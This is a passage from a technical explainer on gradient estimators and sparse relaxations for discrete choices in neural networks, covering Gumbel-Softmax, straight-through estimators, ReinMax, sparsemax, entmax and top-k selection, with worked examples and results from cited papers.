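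Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient vary more from one draw to the next. In the draw above, the gradient on the second logit is −4.2 at τ = 1 and −0.005 at τ = 0.1. If the first uniform number were 0.50 instead of 0.30, the noisy logits of the 3 and the 7 would be almost equal, and the gradient would be −5.0 at τ = 1 and −39 at τ = 0.1.

At low temperatures, nearly all of the gradient comes from near-ties. The chance of a near-tie shrinks roughly in proportion to τ, while the gradient at a near-tie grows like 1/τ. As τ falls, the average gradient approaches the true value of −4.5, but the variance grows like 1/τ. The standard deviation of the gradient for the second logit is roughly 13 at τ = 0.1 and 44 at τ = 0.01. Both are much higher than the 3.1 for REINFORCE with a baseline in this example, even though Gumbel-Softmax is meant to improve on REINFORCE.

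That comparison changes when a program makes many selections. With 26 selections whose losses add up, the noise in REINFORCE rose to about 27, while that of Gumbel-Softmax at τ = 0.1 stayed at 13 because backpropagation separates each selection's contribution to the loss. At τ = 1 its noise was far smaller, since no draw can give the second logit a gradient larger than 10.7 in magnitude. Training usually starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

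*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* tested the method on images of handwritten digits, using networks that made sets of ten-way choices. The networks used soft samples in training and one-hot vectors in evaluation. When predicting the bottom half of a digit from the top half, the test loss (a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better) was 59.0, compared with 73.1 for REINFORCE. For a generative model of whole digits, the losses were 101.5 and 110.6. *The Concrete Distribution* compared its relaxation with VIMCO, a stronger relative of REINFORCE that uses several samples. The relaxation did better in some tests and worse in others. The paper also recommends computing the exact average over the discrete choices wherever that is computationally feasible.

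### The straight-through version

A network trained on blends must later work with one-hot vectors. The straight-through estimator avoids this change by using the hard choice in the forward pass and the gradient of the soft weights in the backward pass. In code, the component returns `soft + stop_gradient(hard − soft)`. This expression equals the hard vector, but backpropagation treats the bracketed part as a constant and differentiates only the first term.

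The forward and backward passes don't match, because the backward pass multiplies the slope of the loss at the hard output by the derivative of weights that the forward pass never used. The simplest version samples an option and uses the noise-free softmax in the backward pass. If the component reads the 3, the slope of the loss is 2(3 − 7) = −8. The predicted change in loss from switching to the 7 is therefore −8 × 4 = −32, but the real change is −16. If the component reads the 7, the slope is zero, so the predicted change from switching to the 3 is also zero, but the loss would actually rise by 16.

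Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, proved that this is how the simple estimator works in general. Its average is a first-order approximation of the true gradient, in which the slope at one option stands in for the difference in loss between two. They then reduced the error by averaging the slopes at both options, a standard technique for solving differential equations called Heun's method. For the 3 and the 7 the average slope is −4, which gives the correct change of −16. Their estimator, ReinMax, achieves this on average while evaluating the loss at only one sampled option. If D is the sampled one-hot vector, p the softmax weights, g the gradient of the loss with respect to D, and J(q) = diag(q) − qqᵀ, then

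$$\hat\nabla_{\text{ReinMax}} = 2\,g\,J\!\left(\tfrac{p + D}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g\,J(p)$$

In the running example, the two estimators give these gradients on the three logits:

| Value read | Probability | Simple straight-through | ReinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.520 | (5.6, −8.2, 2.5) | (5.4, −6.2, 0.8) |
| 7 | 0.385 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.095 | (8.4, −12.2, 3.8) | (−6.2, −13.9, 20.1) |
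| Average | | (3.7, −5.4, 1.7) | (2.2, −4.5, 2.3) |

For squared error, ReinMax matches the gradient of the expected loss exactly, because Heun's method is exact for that loss. The simple estimator makes a hard choice in the forward pass, but its gradient averages to that of the plain softmax blend. Its average gradient is therefore zero when the blend happens to equal the right answer, which is the problem that noise was supposed to solve.

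Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax uses the argmax of the noisy logits in the forward pass and differentiates the softmax of the same noisy logits, at temperature τ, in the backward pass. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which concerns image generation, attributes the estimator's bias to the distance between the hard and soft vectors and argues that this bias need not vanish as τ approaches 0. As τ falls, near-ties, where the two vectors differ most, become rarer, but the gradients there grow just as fast.

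Whether any bias remains as the temperature approaches zero depends on the loss. With squared error none does, because near-ties go to each option about equally often, so the gradient averages the loss's slopes at the two options, as Heun's method does. If the loss were the fourth power of the error, the average gradient on the second logit would approach twice the true value. The bias of fully soft Gumbel-Softmax vanishes in the same limit.

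Results are mixed on whether the mismatch is worth accepting. In the digit experiments, soft training had a lower loss than straight-through training, 59.0 against 59.7 on the half-digit task and 101.5 against 107.8 on the generative model, even though the evaluation used hard choices. In *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts human movement into tokens from a set of 512 codes, removing straight-through training raised the final validation loss from 0.36 to 0.99 and left 323 codes unused. The difference may depend on how well the rest of each network handled blends, but the two systems differ in too many ways to tell.

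### Reducing the noise again

ReinMax removes bias but increases variance. In the table above, its standard deviation on the third logit is 5.8, compared with 1.4 for the simple estimator. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, measured a similar difference in a small generative model, 7.4 against 2.7. They traced the increase to the term that contains the sampled vector D. Replacing D in that term with the fixed argmax of the logits reduced the standard deviation to 2.9 but added so much bias that the estimator no longer worked in practice.

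An older method, Gumbel-Rao, reduces the variance of the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax gradient estimate without changing its average. Many noise draws lead to the same hard choice, and only the backward pass depends on which of them occurred. Gumbel-Rao therefore picks the hard choice once, runs the network once, and averages the backward derivative over several noise draws that produce that choice.

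Drawing such noise is easy if one thinks of the race again. The winner's arrival time is exponential with a rate equal to the sum of all the rates, Z = Σ exp(zₗ). Exponential waiting times have no memory, so after the winner arrives, each remaining option still needs a fresh exponential time at its own rate. If the Eⱼ are independent exponential variables with rate 1 and option i won, the noisy logits are

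$$z_i + G_i = -\log\frac{E_i}{Z}, \qquad z_j + G_j = -\log\left(\frac{E_i}{Z} + \frac{E_j}{e^{z_j}}\right) \quad (j \neq i)$$

According to Wang and Bui, estimators that use this averaging are about three times slower than the others. They combined the averaging with ReinMax in two new estimators, and both outperformed ReinMax at training generative models with discrete variables. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with a Gumbel-Rao estimate. ReinMax-CV keeps the term but subtracts a correlated Gumbel-Softmax estimate and adds back a less noisy estimate of that estimate's average. In theory this correction leaves the bias unchanged, but in practice ReinMax-CV is more biased than ReinMax because the usual implementation of Gumbel-Rao ignores part of the derivative.

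The best temperature also differs between these estimators. Liu and colleagues found that simple straight-through and ReinMax work best at τ of 1 or more, and straight-through Gumbel-Softmax at 1 or less. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) explains that dividing by a small τ amplifies the Gumbel noise, which is a reason for caution at low temperatures. Someone who swaps one estimator for another in an existing program should therefore retune the temperature.

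### Sampling a whole program

In a Transformer Program, the main use of Gumbel-Softmax is to sample the weights. The logits of all the gates and predicate rows, Φ, together define a probability distribution p(θ | Φ) over complete sets of discrete weights θ. The choices are independent, so the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its choices. For inputs w with correct answers y, training minimises

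$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \Phi)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(w,y)}\left[-\log p(y \mid w; \theta)\right] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbb{E}_{(w,y)}\left[-\log p(y \mid w; \theta_s)\right]$$

Each θₛ is a Gumbel-Softmax sample of all the weights, and S is the number of samples per training step. Friedman and colleagues used S = 1. For the pattern-completion program, each step draws 215 noise values, turns them into 26 sets of soft weights, and runs a batch of 512 sequences through the blended program. Backpropagation then updates the logits and the classifier.

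The whole batch shares one set of sampled weights, so a larger batch averages out the differences between sequences but not the noise in the weights. Only a larger S or more steps can average out that noise. On the RASP tasks, 250 passes over 16,000 examples take about 8,000 steps, which gives about 8,000 sampled programs.

With hard samples, spreading probability over several programs would bring no lasting advantage under this objective, because for a fixed classifier, the average loss over a distribution of programs can't be lower than the loss of the best program in it. A blend of programs, however, can have a lower loss than any of the programs it is made from.

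Sampling the choices independently causes a different problem. If each of the 26 choices has a 90% probability of being right, only about 6% of hard samples would get all of them right. Most of the programs used to train the classifier would then contain at least one mistake, although some predicate rows are harmless when wrong. Independent sampling also can't correlate two choices that work only together. If the first head copies the right thing in half of the samples and the second head reads its output in half, both happen in a quarter of them.

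After training, extraction discards the noise and takes the option with the highest logit for every choice, which gives the single most probable program. On five of the seven RASP tasks, the best program found this way got more than 99% of tokens right. On the other two, the best programs got 98.4% for counting how many distinct tokens share a frequency and 75.7% for listing tokens by frequency.

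### Sampling inside attention

A categorical head also has to select one position to attend to, and Friedman and colleagues apply Gumbel-Softmax again to each row of attention scores. This samples an activation instead of a weight. The scores depend on the input, so every position of every sequence needs its own noise. In a batch of 512 sequences of length 8, each categorical head makes 4,096 noisy attention selections per step, while each of its gates makes one selection for the entire batch.

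Training can also raise the logit of a gate until the noise almost never changes the outcome, but an attention score in a Transformer Program cannot exceed 1. Suppose one of eight positions matches with a score of 1 and the others score 0. If standard Gumbel noise is added directly to these scores, as the published formula suggests, the matching position is chosen with probability e/(e + 7), or 28%.

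Lowering the temperature τ would make the wrong selections sharper but no less frequent, because τ divides both the scores and the noise. The extracted program has no noise and always picks the match, so later layers would receive much cleaner inputs after training than during it. Rescaling the scores or leaving out the attention noise would avoid the problem.

Sampled weights and sampled activations are also converted to code differently. A sampled weight becomes a constant, such as the name of the variable that a head reads. A sampled activation has to become a rule that works for any input. Most networks that sample activations have no such rule, but a Transformer Program does because its attention scores come from a small table of discrete matches.

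### A transformer with a discrete controller

Rafiuddin and Khan (2026), in *Emergent Discrete Controller Modules for Symbolic Planning in Transformers*, use Gumbel-Softmax on activations to choose operations. They start from an ordinary 12-layer transformer and add a small controller to every second layer. The controllers share a program state made up of eight registers, which are vectors of 64 numbers, and a set of flags. At each controller, the model pools its token vectors into a summary, and a linear map turns the summary into five logits, one per operation:

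- ASSIGN writes a value to a register.
- ADD adds a value to a register.
- COMPARE compares two registers and sets a flag.
- BRANCH uses the flags to choose between two small networks, which update the state.
- NOOP does nothing.

Gumbel-Softmax turns the logits into weights y. The model computes the results of all five operations and uses their average, weighted by y, as the new state. It uses softmaxes without noise to choose which registers to read and write. A comparison returns σ(κd), where d is the difference between the registers, σ is the logistic function and κ sets the sharpness. The model adds the change in the state back into the residual stream. Rafiuddin and Khan's method can also switch the operation choice to the straight-through version late in training.

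They prove that such a model can simulate any program of limited length built from these operations, and they bound the error of soft execution. If S is the soft state after L steps and S* is the state of the discrete program, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert S^{(L)} - S^{*(L)} \rVert \le C\left(\tau + \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)$$

The proof adds up the errors from blended operations, blended register addresses and soft comparisons at each step, and allows each step to magnify the error accumulated so far by a factor of up to Λ. Over L steps, this multiplies the single-step error by (Λᴸ − 1)/(Λ − 1), which is part of C. This factor is L when Λ is 1, but when Λ is 1.5 it is about 21 after six steps and about 10⁵⁶ after 320. The bound guarantees that the error vanishes for a program of fixed length as the choices harden, but it can be useless at the temperatures people use for training.

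The proof also assumes that the correct operation, the correct registers and every comparison lead their alternatives by some fixed margin. It does not show that training will produce such margins. It also does not show that the discrete program being followed solves the task, since a model can execute the wrong program with almost no relaxation error.

The treatment of noise is a more serious problem. By the Gumbel-max trick, the probability that noise leads the model to pick a wrong operation depends only on the logits. If the correct operation's logit leads the other four by 2, that probability is 35%, and lowering τ does not change it. Even with a lead of 5, it is 2.6% per step and 15% over six steps. Rafiuddin and Khan give a separate formula for the chance of a wrong operation, which correctly omits τ. But their proof of the combined bound uses the fixed margin between the logits instead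 of the random margin that results from adding noise. The bound therefore holds as stated only without noise, as when the trained model takes the argmax of its logits. With noise, the error vanishes only if the logits also grow without limit.

The measured results are strong all the same. Rafiuddin and Khan trained on lists and graphs of up to 80 items and tested on up to 320. They compared their model with a plain transformer and with a "soft" version of the controller that blends the operations at a constant temperature of 1. The table gives the percentage of test examples with an entirely correct output, averaged over nine runs:

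| Task | Size | Plain transformer | Soft controller | Gumbel-Softmax controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 80 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Sorting | 320 | 38.7 | 66.3 | 91.6 |
| Summing a list | 80 | 88.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Summing a list | 320 | 41.2 | 72.9 | 93.8 |
| Breadth-first search of a graph | 80 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 95.3 |
| Breadth-first search of a graph | 320 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 83.5 |

The Gumbel-Softmax controller's advantage over the soft one grows with size, from 4 to 25 percentage points on sorting. That fits the idea that small errors from blending accumulate. Across runs, models whose operation choices had lower entropy were also more accurate on long inputs (a correlation of −0.81). Some errors looked like direct effects of soft execution. In 4.6% of the longest sorting examples, the model moved to the next write position before the comparison flag had settled, and put an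 item one place off.

The soft controller lacks both the Gumbel noise and the falling temperature, so the comparison does not show that the noise is responsible. A plain softmax with the same temperature schedule would separate the two effects, but the baselines do not include one.

The simulation theorem doesn't explain the results on long inputs either. It requires one controller step for each program step, and the tested model has six controllers. Sorting 320 numbers by pairwise comparison takes more than 2,000 comparisons in the worst case, so the ordinary attention and feed-forward layers must do much of the sorting. The controllers matter, since disabling them reduced sorting accuracy at size 320 from 91.6% to 44.8%. But this drop doesn't show that they run a sorting algorithm, because removing any component that the other layers depend on would lower accuracy.

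Rafiuddin and Khan also report that the chosen operations agreed with those of a reference sorting algorithm 92.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the soft controller. This is weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than it seems, because six controller steps can't reproduce a full sort, and the training loss on these tasks could include a small term that rewarded agreement with the reference operations. The log of operations is readable, but it leaves out everything the surrounding transformer computes, so nobody could run it as a program, unlike the Python code from a Transformer Program.

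## Sparsemax for choices with exact zeros

A softmax gives every option some weight at any temperature, with or without Gumbel noise. Sparsemax is a relaxation that can give an option a weight of exactly zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it as the point of the probability simplex closest to the logits. With a temperature τ, that is

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(z/\tau) = \underset{p \,\in\, \text{simplex}}{\arg\min}\; \lVert p - z/\tau \rVert^2$$

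### Computing the weights

Subtracting the same amount from every logit gives the nearest vector whose entries sum to 1. In the running example at τ = 1, the logits 1.2, 0.9 and −0.5 sum to 1.6, so the amount to subtract is 0.2 and the result is (1.0, 0.7, −0.7). A weight can't be negative, so sparsemax sets the third to zero and repeats the subtraction on the other two logits. They sum to 2.1, and subtracting 0.55 from each gives final weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

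The number 0.55 is the threshold: logits above it keep the excess, and logits below it get nothing. Martins and Astudillo give a procedure that finds the threshold for any number of options:

1. Divide the logits by τ and sort them from highest to lowest, z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ …
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k z₍ₖ₎ is greater than the sum of the top k logits.
3. Subtract 1 from that sum and divide by k to get the threshold t.
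4. Give each option the weight max(zᵢ − t, 0).

In the example, k = 2 passes the test in step 2 because 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 is greater than the sum, 2.1. k = 3 fails because 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5 is less than the sum, 1.6, so the third option gets probability zero.

Rearranging the test shows what τ does. In terms of the original logits, the option ranked k-th gets some weight only if

$$\tau > \sum_{j<k} \left(z_{(j)} - z_{(k)}\right)$$

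The right side is the sum of the score gaps between an option and every option that scores higher. The third option trails the two above it by 1.7 and 1.4, which add up to 3.1, so its weight is zero at any temperature up to 3.1.

### Options outside the support

The options with nonzero weight form the support S. Inside it, each weight is pᵢ = zᵢ/τ − t, and the threshold is t = (Σ zⱼ/τ − 1)/|S|, where the sum runs over S. Raising one supported logit therefore raises the threshold by 1/(τ|S|) times as much, which gives

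$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\tau}\left(\delta_{ij} - \dfrac{1}{|S|}\right) & \text{if } i, j \in S \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the output y is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 7 = 4.4, close to the softmax's 4.35. By the chain rule, the gradient on a supported logit is 2(y − 7)(vⱼ − v̄)/τ, where v̄ is the plain average of the supported values, here 5. The gradient on the three logits is (10.4, −10.4, 0), compared with (3.7, −5.4, 1.7) for softmax. Softmax multiplies each option's gradient by its weight, so the logits of options with little weight change slowly. Sparsemax does not scale the gradients of supported options by their weights, and it gives the other options no gradient.

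That is harmless here, because the third variable holds the wrong value. Suppose instead that the right answer were 1, which only the third variable holds. The gradient becomes (−13.6, 13.6, 0), so gradient descent raises the logit of the 3, lowers that of the 7 and doesn't change that of the correct option. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step moves the logits to 1.88, 0.22 and −0.5. The first option then has all the weight, the component outputs 3, and every gradient is zero. Softmax would have given the third logit a gradient of −2.1, so gradient descent would have started to raise it.

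More training would not bring the third option back. The gradients on the supported logits sum to zero, since each is proportional to a deviation from the average, so a plain gradient step leaves the sum of those logits unchanged. The threshold therefore stays the same if the support does, and can only rise if an option drops out. Without noise, an option that leaves the support never returns while the temperature stays fixed or falls. Adam can bring an option back because it rescales each logit's step separately, but nothing steers it towards the right one.

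Dong and Arık (2023), in *SLM*, call the result support collapse. Their system uses sparsemax to choose which input features a model should read. It was meant to keep 30 of the 100 features in one dataset, but the support shrank to well below 10 within 15 passes over the data. They prevented this by rescaling the logits at every step so that the support had the intended size.

Attention weights are less likely to get stuck at zero than the gates and predicate matrices of a Transformer Program. A gate's logits are parameters that only their own gradient can change. An ordinary transformer uses shared parameters to compute attention scores for each input, so a position that gets no weight in one sequence can gain some after training on others.

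### A frozen choice

The second-ranked option trails only the first, so it has weight only while τ is greater than the gap between the top two logits. Once the gap is at least τ, the output is exactly one-hot. The support then has one member, the Jacobian entry for it is 1 − 1/1 = 0, and the choice freezes. In the example the gap is 0.3:

| Temperature | Sparsemax weights | Gradient on the second logit, sparsemax | Gradient on the second logit, softmax |
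|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.55, 0.45, 0) | −2.9 | −2.2 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.35, 0) | −10.4 | −5.4 |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.20, 0) | −25.6 | −9.8 |
| 0.31 | (0.98, 0.02, 0) | −50.8 | −15.0 |
| 0.3 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −15.4 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | −13.8 |

The sparsemax gradient is largest just before it becomes zero, so its size doesn't show that it is about to vanish. At τ = 0.3 the component reads the 3 and its loss is 16, and further cooling or training doesn't change that. The softmax gradient also shrinks but never becomes exactly zero, although at τ = 0.01 it was already small enough to be lost to rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

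The table holds the logits fixed while the temperature falls. In training the logits would change, and at τ = 1 a single step with a learning rate of 0.05 would put the 7 ahead, at 1.42 against 0.68. Annealing freezes a wrong choice only if the temperature falls too low before training corrects the logits. That can easily happen in a program with several layers, because a gate may freeze before an earlier head has learned to write anything useful.

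### What noise changes

Adding Gumbel noise to the logits before the projection gives Gumbel-Sparsemax. The gap between the top two now differs from draw to draw, so a choice that would be frozen without noise still gets a gradient in some draws. The Gumbel-max trick shows how often. Option i leads all the others by at least τ exactly when it would still win with its logit lowered by τ. If pᵢ is its softmax probability at a temperature of 1, the chance of a one-hot draw is

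$$P(\text{one-hot}) = \sum_i \frac{p_i e^{-\tau}}{1 - p_i + p_i e^{-\tau}}$$

In the example, this is 83% at τ = 0.3, so about one draw in six still has a gradient. At τ = 0.1, about one in 18 does. Exclusion also becomes temporary, because Gumbel noise has no upper limit and can lift any option into the support, but such draws become rare as the logits grow further apart.

The 83% can also be an advantage, because in those draws the rest of the network receives exactly what a hard choice would give it, without the mismatch of the straight-through estimator. Gumbel-Softmax samples only come close to one-hot vectors. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) describes the same difference for Gaussian noise. Applying sparsemax after the noise produces samples on the corners and edges of the simplex with positive probability, whereas softmax keeps every sample in the interior.

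### Between softmax and sparsemax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, showed that softmax and sparsemax belong to one family, α-entmax. Each member picks the weights that maximise the average logit plus an entropy term, which rewards spreading the weight out. The members differ only in which entropy they use. For α above 1, the solution again has a threshold:

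$$p_i = \left[(\alpha - 1)\,z_i/\tau - t\right]_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

The bracket with a plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, and t again makes the weights sum to 1. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and softmax is the limit as α approaches 1. The usual compromise is α = 1.5, which gives weights of 0.61, 0.39 and 0 in the example at τ = 1.

The Jacobian has one form for the whole family. If sᵢ is pᵢ^(2−α) inside the support and 0 outside, then

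$$J = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\mathrm{diag}(s) - \frac{ss^\top}{\sum_i s_i}\right)$$

For sparsemax, every supported sᵢ is 1, so the Jacobian is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0), as Peters and colleagues point out. For α = 1.5, sᵢ is the square root of the weight, so an option's gradient fades to zero as the option leaves the support instead of vanishing abruptly. The output is one-hot once the gap is at least τ/(α − 1), so as τ falls, 1.5-entmax freezes later than sparsemax, at τ = 0.15 instead of 0.3 in the example.

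Training can also choose α. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, gave every attention head its own α, equal to 1 plus a logistic function of a trainable number, which keeps it between 1 and 2. Changing α also moves the threshold, so they differentiated the condition that defines the weights. Their result simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial \alpha} = r_i - q_i \sum_j r_j, \qquad r_i = \frac{p_i}{(\alpha-1)^2} - \frac{p_i \log p_i}{\alpha-1}$$

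where q is the vector s rescaled to sum to 1. For a one-hot output this derivative is zero for every option. A gate with its own α therefore couldn't thaw itself by learning a lower one. A head in a transformer can, because all its rows of attention share one α and some of them will still be soft.

On English-to-German translation, the learned version scored 26.9 BLEU (a measure of overlap with reference translations), against 26.0 for softmax. On three smaller datasets it gained between 0.1 and 0.2. How α changed during training is more informative for program learning. Most of the heads that Correia and colleagues plotted became denser at first, and some began to grow sparser after about a thousand steps. In one head, α fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2, among the sparsest. The model learned α without a preset schedule, so this is some evidence that selections train better when they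 begin soft.

### Sparse attention on long inputs

A program that works on 64 tokens should also work on 640, but softmax attention makes that difficult. Suppose one position matches a query and its score is 5 higher than every other score. Softmax gives the match a weight of 0.70 among 64 positions but only 0.009 among 16,384, because the thousands of tiny weights on the other positions add up. Sparsemax at τ = 1 gives the match a weight of 1 at both lengths.

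Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove in general that adding a position always lowers every other softmax weight, while entmax weights with α above 1 stay the same if the new score is low enough. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) explains this difference in terms of kernels. Softmax attention averages values with a Gaussian kernel, whose tails never reach zero, whereas sparsemax corresponds to a kernel that is zero beyond a finite distance.

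But the spread of the scores also grows with length, so entmax at a fixed temperature can become too selective. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore proposed ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by δ + β(log n)^γ, where n is the length. Each head computes β and γ from the input, and a negative γ makes attention softer as the input grows. They trained small transformers on sequences of length 64 and tested them on longer ones. SSMax, one of the baselines, is a softmax whose scores grow with log n. Both entmax versions used α = 1.5. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct:

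| Task | Test length | Softmax | SSMax | Entmax | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative recall | 64× | 97.8 | 98.3 | 92.7 | 99.6 |
| Associative recall | 256× | 80.2 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 99.0 |
| Associative recall | 1,024× | 3.0 | 26.7 | 9.3 | 95.3 |
| Reversal | 1.5× | 36.0 | 54.6 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Reversal | 4× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.5 | 96.4 |
| Sorting | 2× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 4× | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.8 | 79.7 |

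Exact zeros accounted for the gains on reversal and sorting, where scaling a softmax helped little or not at all, though no method sorted sequences eight times the training length. On associative recall, which asks for the value stored with a key, plain entmax did worse than softmax at 64 and 256 times the training length. Scaling mattered more than exact zeros on that task, and also in a 420-million-parameter language model that had to find a passkey in 16,000 tokens of filler after training on sequences of 2,048. Softmax found it 0.8% of the time, entmax 1.2%, SSMax 75.2% and ASEntmax 97.4%. ASEntmax's scaling is more flexible than SSMax's, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the zeros alone.

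How well entmax works also depends on how the model encodes position. In *AdaSplash-2*, Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) trained billion-parameter language models with α = 1.5 and tested them on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. When half the heads had no position information and the other half were biased toward nearby tokens, entmax scored 39.4 at 32,000 tokens and softmax scored 36.8. With rotary encoding, which is standard in large language models, entmax scored 23.4 and softmax 27.3. Rotary encoding makes attention scores rise and fall with distance, and Vasylenko and colleagues show that an entmax threshold can turn the dips into stretches where a head gives every token zero weight.

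A head with α = 1.5 can still average dozens of positions, and the rest of the network is an ordinary transformer, so these models are not programs. But one property does carry over to program learning. Irrelevant positions can't dilute a selection once their weights are exactly zero, however many of them there are.

### The cost of the threshold

Softmax needs only the sum of the exponentials, which a GPU can accumulate in one pass over the scores. An entmax threshold depends on which scores exceed it, so finding it takes a sort or repeated passes, and the speed gap widens with longer inputs. Correia and colleagues' translation models trained at 90% of softmax speed with α fixed at 1.5 and at 75% with learned α.

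Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025), in *AdaSplash*, search for the threshold with Halley's method, which uses the first and second derivatives, and halve the interval instead whenever a step lands outside the known bounds. With α = 1.5, this combination reached machine precision in three iterations, compared with 23 for halving alone. Their code also skips blocks of the attention matrix in which every weight is zero. A training step of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 took 1.03 seconds with AdaSplash, compared with 0.98 for an optimised softmax, 3.61 for entmax with sorting and 7.78 for entmax with plain halving. The final validation loss was 3.263, slightly better than the 3.283 with softmax.

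*AdaSplash-2* makes a better first guess at the threshold by using a rough histogram of the scores, held in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. With B bins, the guess is within 1/B of the true threshold on the rescaled scores, and one or two corrections are usually enough. On a single A6000 GPU, training steps were as fast as with FlashAttention-2, a standard softmax implementation, once more than about 60% of the blocks were zero, and over twice as fast at the highest sparsity. The speedup comes mostly from the backward pass, since the forward pass still has to read the keys several times. This makes text generation harder to speed up, a problem *EntmaxKV* (2026) addresses.

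The compute needed to sort logits matters for attention over long inputs, but it is negligible for the gates and predicate rows of a Transformer Program, where there are only three or ten logits to sort.

### Where sparsemax suits program learning

Sparsemax works best when a selection has only a few options still in contention. A gate with weights of (0.65, 0.35, 0) reads two variables and not the third, so someone inspecting a half-trained program can rule out connections without choosing a cutoff for small weights. If every selection becomes one-hot, a state softmax can only approach, the soft and hard models are the same function, and the soft-hard gap (the accuracy lost by making the choices hard) is zero.

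Piecewise linear weights are also much easier for automatic solvers to handle than exponentials. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses sparsemax for this reason but notes that ordinary attention still multiplies queries by keys and weights by values, and that both products are hard for a solver. The paper removes the first product by replacing the learned scores with a fixed rule about tokens and positions, much like a predicate in a Transformer Program.

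An option with zero weight can still be correct, because sparsemax allows the same kind of false solution as a plain softmax. If the right answer in the example were 3, weights of (0, 1/3, 2/3) would give a loss of zero even though the correct variable has zero weight.

Early in training, sparsemax without noise excludes options before there is any evidence against them. Suppose a predicate row has ten options whose initial logits are spaced 0.2 apart. At τ = 1, only the top three have nonzero weight, and the other seven get no gradient from the first step on. All ten have nonzero weight only when τ is above 9. Starting with equal logits avoids the problem initially, but the first few updates depend on components that are still random and can push the right option out.

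An experiment with a stricter mechanism than sparsemax shows how much early commitment can hurt training. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes attention that reads only from a key that matches the query exactly. When a 77-million-parameter language model used this rule from the first step, no query ever matched a key, every attention output stayed at zero, and the validation loss ended at 5.50. Hardening the rule gradually lowered the final loss to 3.54. The model trained through a substitute gradient, so it didn't fail in the same way as a frozen sparsemax, but in both cases the selection hardened before there was anything useful to select.

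Ordinary transformers can train with sparse attention from the start, as the translation models with a fixed α of 1.5 did. But when Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins converted pretrained softmax models, they raised α gradually from 1 over the first billion of two billion training tokens. There is more reason to delay sparsity in the gates of a program, because they have no other inputs that could revive an excluded option. Zhang and colleagues start with Gumbel-Softmax and shift towards Gumbel-Sparsemax during training.

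## Top-k for choosing several options

Top-k selection keeps the k options with the highest logits and ignores the rest. This is useful when a step of a program needs several options, because softmax and sparsemax both converge to a single option as the temperature falls. For example, a component has to read two memory cells to add two numbers, and RASP's aggregate operation averages every marked position. A search might keep a few candidate positions in one layer and narrow them down in the next, and a large network might send each token to a few of its many operations.

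Two separate one-option selections wouldn't replace top-k, because both could pick the same cell. However, top-k returns an unordered set, which works for sums and averages but not for subtraction. It also requires choosing k in advance, so it can't replace the numerical heads of a Transformer Program, which count however many positions match.

### A gradient for the kept options only

In its usual form, top-k drops the lower logits and applies a softmax to the rest. In the running example with k = 2, it keeps the logits 1.2 and 0.9, which gives weights of about 0.57 and 0.43 and an output of 4.70. If the program should average the second and third variables, the right answer is (7 + 1)/2 = 4, and the gradient on the three logits is (−1.4, 1.4, 0). Gradient descent therefore raises the logit of the 3, which the program shouldn't read, and lowers the logit of the 7, which it should. It stops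 when the weights reach 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 7 = 4.

With only one training input, such a coincidence is easy. Suppose instead that the three variables hold independent random values on each input, all with a variance of 1. If the first variable has weight a and the second has weight 1 − a, the average loss is

$$L(a) = a^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - a\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The loss is lowest at a = 1/4. Training now correctly moves weight from the first variable to the second, but the first still ends up with a quarter. The two weights have to sum to 1, so they must include the half that should go to the third variable, and splitting that half evenly between them gives the smallest squared error. Plain gradient descent takes the first two logits to 0.50 and 1.60, both well above the third at −0.5. The loss stays at 0.375, although choosing the right pair would bring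 it to zero.

*Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (Gong, Sun and Li, 2026) describes the general problem that the gradient adjusts the weights of options already selected but doesn't directly teach the model which options to select. If the component gives all selected options equal weight, as RASP's aggregate does, even those options get no gradient.

An excluded option can return if a kept option does badly enough that its logit falls below the excluded one's, but this swap doesn't depend on whether the excluded option would do well. The swap is also abrupt, as *LD-MoLE* (2025) points out, because an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change the selected set and make the gradient jump.

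Early choices can also reinforce themselves. Training improves the components that produce the selected options and adapts later layers to those options, while the components that produce an excluded option may get no training. An option that was the better choice at the start may therefore do poorly by the time the model selects it.

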